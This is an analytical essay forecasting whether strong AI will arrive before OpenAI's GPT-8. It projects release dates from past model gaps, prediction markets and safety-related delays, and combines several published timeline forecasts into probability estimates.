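A model number is a good deadline for a forecast about what one product can do, because anyone can test the product on the day it comes out. But it is a poor unit for measuring progress. LeCun assumed that thousands of generations would change nothing, and *GPT-8 may not be ASI* predicted that GPT-8 would struggle with problems that AI solved in the year of GPT-6. Both forecasts had little basis for saying how much one generation would add.

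### What short-term accuracy shows about strong AI

A good record of forecasting AI test results shows that a forecaster can judge how fast measurable abilities are improving. Forecasting a date for strong AI also requires judging how much improvement is enough, and nobody has a record on that because strong AI hasn't arrived yet. Writing about the 2016 survey, Levermore similarly said he had found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good over decades.

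A forecaster can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about when strong AI will arrive. Participants in Epoch AI's survey predicted FrontierMath results almost perfectly a year ahead, and they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Someone who agreed with them about every test score could put the 50% date at 2050, because they think high scores are little evidence that an AI could run a hospital.

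Forecasters have misjudged before how much one achievement implies about a machine's other abilities. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it was time to panic if a machine solved a Millennium Prize problem. A machine has now solved one, and he is impatient with people who say they never doubted it would and name some new achievement that would change their minds. He is right that they should admit their surprise. But the models that do this mathematics still can't reliably do many ordinary jobs, so his colleagues also overestimated what else such a machine could do.

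The recent record gives some reason to expect strong AI sooner than forecasters who relied on the slower trend did. If someone in 2024 expected it to take 20 years and AI is improving 1.5 times as fast as they assumed, it should take about 13. But forecasts that already account for the faster trend don't need this correction. Todd says he had fixed his main errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, so it would be a mistake to shorten his newer forecasts to correct for errors in the older ones.

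Company leaders' forecasts need correcting in the other direction, toward later dates. If Todd's rule for six-month forecasts held over longer periods, it would multiply their predicted waits by a factor of between one and three. Demis Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of "two to three years" would become two to nine years, putting AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. This extends the rule far beyond the 18 months of evidence behind it, but it is a fairer use of the leaders' record than taking their dates literally or ignoring them.

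## When is GPT-8 likely to be released, and would strong AI come first?

If each of OpenAI's next two GPT generations takes as long as the latest one did, it will release GPT-8 around November 2028. If they take as long as the two slowest did, GPT-8 will come at the end of 2031. To come first, strong AI would therefore have to arrive within about two to five years. Published forecasts, with some interpolation, put the chance of that between 5% and 72%.

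### Projecting from earlier releases

OpenAI has brought out six whole-numbered models in just over eight years:

| Model | Released | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 13 |

GPT-8 is two steps beyond GPT-6, so each projection adds two gaps to September 2026:

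- two gaps of 13 months, like the latest one, give November 2028;
- two average gaps, of 19.8 months each, give December 2029;
- the two longest gaps, of 34 and 29 months, give December 2031.

Five gaps are very few to project from, and their lengths depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model until November, and it kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021. Counting from those later dates, the gaps are 17, 24, 16, 29 and 13 months. The average stays the same, because it depends only on the first and last dates, but the slowest projection becomes earlier, at February 2031.

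The latest gap between releases is probably the best guide to when GPT-7 will come out, since OpenAI was a much smaller company with fewer rivals when it took 34 months to release GPT-4. It is a weaker guide to GPT-8, because growth in computing power may be slowing by 2028. All these dates are for products with these names, whatever their scale. At the growth rates given earlier, a model at GPT-8's level of scale would arrive in 2033 at the earliest.

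### Clues about GPT-7 and GPT-8

Polymarket's *GPT-7 released by...?* opened the day after GPT-6 Astra came out. Early traders gave GPT-7 a 26% chance of release by the end of June 2027 and a 76% chance by the end of that year. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, it reaches 50% in late September 2027, just under 13 months after Astra. That fits the fastest projection, but the traders may simply have assumed that the last gap between releases would repeat. They had bet only $4,679 in total, so one person could easily have moved either price. There seems to be no similar market on GPT-8.

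OpenAI has given no date for either model. Boris Power's remark about its research on them shows only that the company intends to make them. In early November, Sam Altman said at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that the "next-generation GPT" behind the Navier–Stokes proof would be out soon, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI had set 10,000 agents running on that model to work on the problem, and they had a proof after 88 hours.

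Astra went on sale on 3 September, while those agents were still working. OpenAI was therefore already using a more advanced model when it launched Astra. Two months later it had still not released that model, so the public sees a new generation some time after OpenAI's researchers do.

### Why the number is a poor clock

OpenAI can call that model GPT-7 or give it an intermediate number such as GPT-6.5. Traders faced the same uncertainty over Astra until the day before its launch. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) compared two markets on the betting site Kalshi on 2 September. A contract that paid $1 if OpenAI released Astra before October cost 98 to 99 cents. One that paid $1 if it released "a model called GPT-6 or greater" by then cost 87 to 89 cents. Traders were nearly certain the model was coming, but thought there was about a 10% chance it would have another name.

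If OpenAI has about a 10% chance of dropping the GPT name at each of the next two steps, the chance that it keeps the name through both is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The real chance is probably higher, since Power was openly discussing GPT-7 and GPT-8 a month later.

GPT-8's release date depends partly on how OpenAI names its models. In February 2025, OpenAI released a very large model as GPT-4.5, but it could have called it GPT-5. The August 2025 model would then have been GPT-6, and Astra would have been GPT-7. GPT-8 would now be one step away instead of two, and another 13-month gap would put its release in October 2027. Strong AI would have about a year less to arrive first, even though the models would be just as capable as they are now.

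Intermediate releases such as GPT-5.6 can also account for most of the progress between two whole-numbered models. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 15 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out two months earlier. If OpenAI's models kept up with the general trend, roughly three quarters of the improvement between GPT-5 and GPT-6 came from models with names beginning with GPT-5.

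The first GPT-8 might not be OpenAI's best model. Polymarket's rules count any general-purpose model numbered 7 or higher as GPT-7, including a version of Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper lines. With GPT-6, OpenAI released the large model first, then the faster, cheaper Sol and Luna on 22 September, as 新智元 reported. It tends to work in that order because it uses large models to train small ones. But if safety tests delayed the large GPT-8, OpenAI could release a small one first, and that would count as GPT-8's release date.

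### Slowdowns and delayed releases

Safety and security reviews have delayed two of OpenAI's releases this year. In June the company postponed GPT-5.6 at the American government's request, and offered it only to vetted partners until the public launch on 9 July. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) also describes a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it. Fried reported that OpenAI then slowed the release of Astra to test it further, after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. A similar delay of one month for each of the next two generations would move the earliest projected date for GPT-8 only from November 2028 to January 2029.

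A deliberate slowdown could matter more. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. Two days later he publicly backed "pacing" AI development. He said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, as 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026) reported. Altman was talking about how fast companies develop AI, not how often they release it, so we can't infer from his remarks how much later GPT-8 would come.

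Anthropic has gone further and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Dario Amodei explains that this is a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

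The six-week delay should have very little effect on when strong AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can presumably start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

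Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects these rules to delay AI progress more than the six-week postponement does, because they would apply to every new model:

| Waiting period | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to AI that matches top experts (TED-AI) |
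|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model and got a similar result for superintelligence. They explain that researchers would keep using the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

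These measures at Anthropic don't directly delay GPT-8, but they slow one of OpenAI's rivals, which makes strong AI very slightly less likely to come first. Strong AI would be more likely to come first if OpenAI held back its releases while research continued. For example, OpenAI might finish GPT-8 in 2028, find that it falls short of strong AI, and spend a year making it safe to sell. If Anthropic, Google or OpenAI's next model reached strong AI during that year, that would count as strong AI arriving before GPT-8.

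### Calculating the probability

To apply the formula for P(T < G) to the three projected release dates, we use illustrative weights of 0.3 for November 2028, 0.4 for December 2029 and 0.3 for December 2031. We assume for now that the dates of strong AI and GPT-8 are independent.

No forecaster has published chances for exactly these three dates, so every percentage for them below is an interpolation or an extrapolation.

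In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, if nobody slows development on purpose. If we start from the midpoint of 50% and assume a 25% chance of arrival in each later year that begins without TED-AI, its overall chance rises to 61% by November 2028, 72% by December 2029 and 84% by December 2031.

Benjamin Todd's article for 80,000 Hours gives a middle forecast. It assigns a 40% chance to transformative AI arriving within the next few years, 30% to it arriving more slowly but before 2036, and 30% to all other outcomes. If "the next few years" runs to the end of 2030 and the chance rises evenly within each period, the chance of arrival by the three dates is 19%, 30% and 46%.

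The median answers of LEAP's experts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the chance rises steadily from zero at the end of 2026, it is only 3%, 5% and 8% by the three dates.

| Forecast | By November 2028 (interpolated) | By December 2029 (interpolated) | By December 2031 (interpolated) | Strong AI before GPT-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 61% (extrapolated) | 72% (extrapolated) | 84% (extrapolated) | 72% |
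| Todd | 19% | 30% | 46% | 32% |
| LEAP experts | 3% | 5% | 8% | 5% |

For Todd's forecast, the sum is:

0.3 × 19% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 46% ≈ 32%

The table shows that the probability of strong AI arriving before GPT-8 depends much more on which forecast of strong AI we use than on when OpenAI releases GPT-8. With Todd's figures, moving GPT-8 from the earliest date to the latest raises the probability from 19% to 46%. Switching from LEAP's forecast to the AI Futures Project's, with the same weights, raises it from 5% to 72%.

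The first row depends least on interpolation. All three release dates fall after 2027, so TED-AI is at least as likely to arrive before GPT-8 as it is to arrive before 2028. Adding the 25% yearly chance gives 64% and 81% for the two ends of the published range. Strong AI is an easier standard to meet than TED-AI, so these forecasters should consider it even more likely.

Todd's row is less certain. If "the next few years" runs to the end of 2032 instead, the result falls from 32% to about 22%. His split is also for transformative AI rather than AGI. It adds up to 70% by 2035, while he says only that the chance of AGI by then seems higher than 50%.

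LEAP's experts answered in April and May, before Astra and the year's main results in mathematics. AI has since beaten several of their short-term forecasts. If they doubled their probability of strong AI before 2032 in response, it would rise to about 10%, still far below Todd's.

### When the two dates are linked

Strong AI and GPT-8 both depend on chips, money and research, so if one comes early, the other probably will too. To show the effect, we split Todd's forecast into two equally likely scenarios, one with fast progress and one with slow. The figures below are invented, but they average to the weights and chances used above.

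| World | Weights for the three GPT-8 dates | Chance of strong AI by each date | Strong AI before GPT-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 30%, 45%, 65% | 40% |
| Slow progress | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 8%, 15%, 27% | 20% |

Averaged over the fast and slow worlds, the chance that strong AI comes before GPT-8 is 30%, slightly below the 32% we got by treating the two dates as independent. In the fast world, strong AI is much more likely by any given date, but GPT-8 also tends to come sooner, so there is less time for strong AI to come first. In the slow world, both tend to come later.

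If progress towards strong AI doubled in speed and OpenAI also released GPT-8 in half the time, the probability that strong AI comes first would not change. It would change if only one of them sped up. Automated AI research could have this effect, because AI can write code and run experiments faster while safety tests and government reviews take as long as before. If progress doubled in speed from the end of 2026 but the three dates for GPT-8 stayed the same, Todd's figures would become 38%, 52% and at least 70%, and strong AI would have about a 53% chance of coming first. OpenAI might respond by moving through version numbers faster, which would cancel part of this gain.

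Slowdowns also move the result in different directions. Each of these changes starts from the 32% in Todd's row:

| What changes | Strong AI before GPT-8 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-8 a year later while all research continues | About 40% |
| All development and all releases stop for the same length of time | 32% |
| Strong AI comes three days later | 32% |
| A waiting period delays strong AI by four months but not GPT-8 | About 29% |
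| There is a 20% chance of a treaty that blocks strong AI until after GPT-8 | About 25% |

The last row is more plausible than it may sound. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project called for countries to delay superintelligence until 2040. A treaty strict enough to do that might also block strong AI but still let companies sell safer models under any name they chose. GPT-8 could then come out on time as an improved office assistant.

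### Ties and definitions

The calculation above leaves out the possibility that GPT-8 is itself the first strong AI, in which case strong AI would not come before GPT-8. Suppose OpenAI tests GPT-8 for four months before releasing it. With Todd's figures, strong AI has about a 3% chance of arriving during those months. If GPT-8 is that strong AI in half of those cases, the probability that strong AI comes first falls from 32% to about 30%.

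The reduction would be larger if OpenAI saved the name GPT-8 for its most impressive model. If OpenAI built strong AI and named it GPT-8 in a quarter of the cases in which strong AI would otherwise have come first, the probability of strong AI coming first would fall from 32% to 24%. To do this, OpenAI would have to skip GPT-7 or bring its plans forward, and so far it has never skipped a whole number.

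The definition of strong AI can change the result more than any of this. By Greg Brockman's standard, the probability that strong AI comes first is already 100%. Metaculus' weaker question had a median date of September 2027, more than a year before the earliest projection for GPT-8, so strong AI would probably come first by that standard too.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters and LEAP's experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Definitions don't explain the gap between their forecasts, because the project's standard of ability is at least as high as LEAP's, yet its forecasters expect AI to meet it decades sooner.

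Under LEAP's definition, strong AI must be commercially available, so an industry-wide hold on new releases would delay it as well as GPT-8. The hold would therefore do little or nothing to make strong AI more likely to come first.
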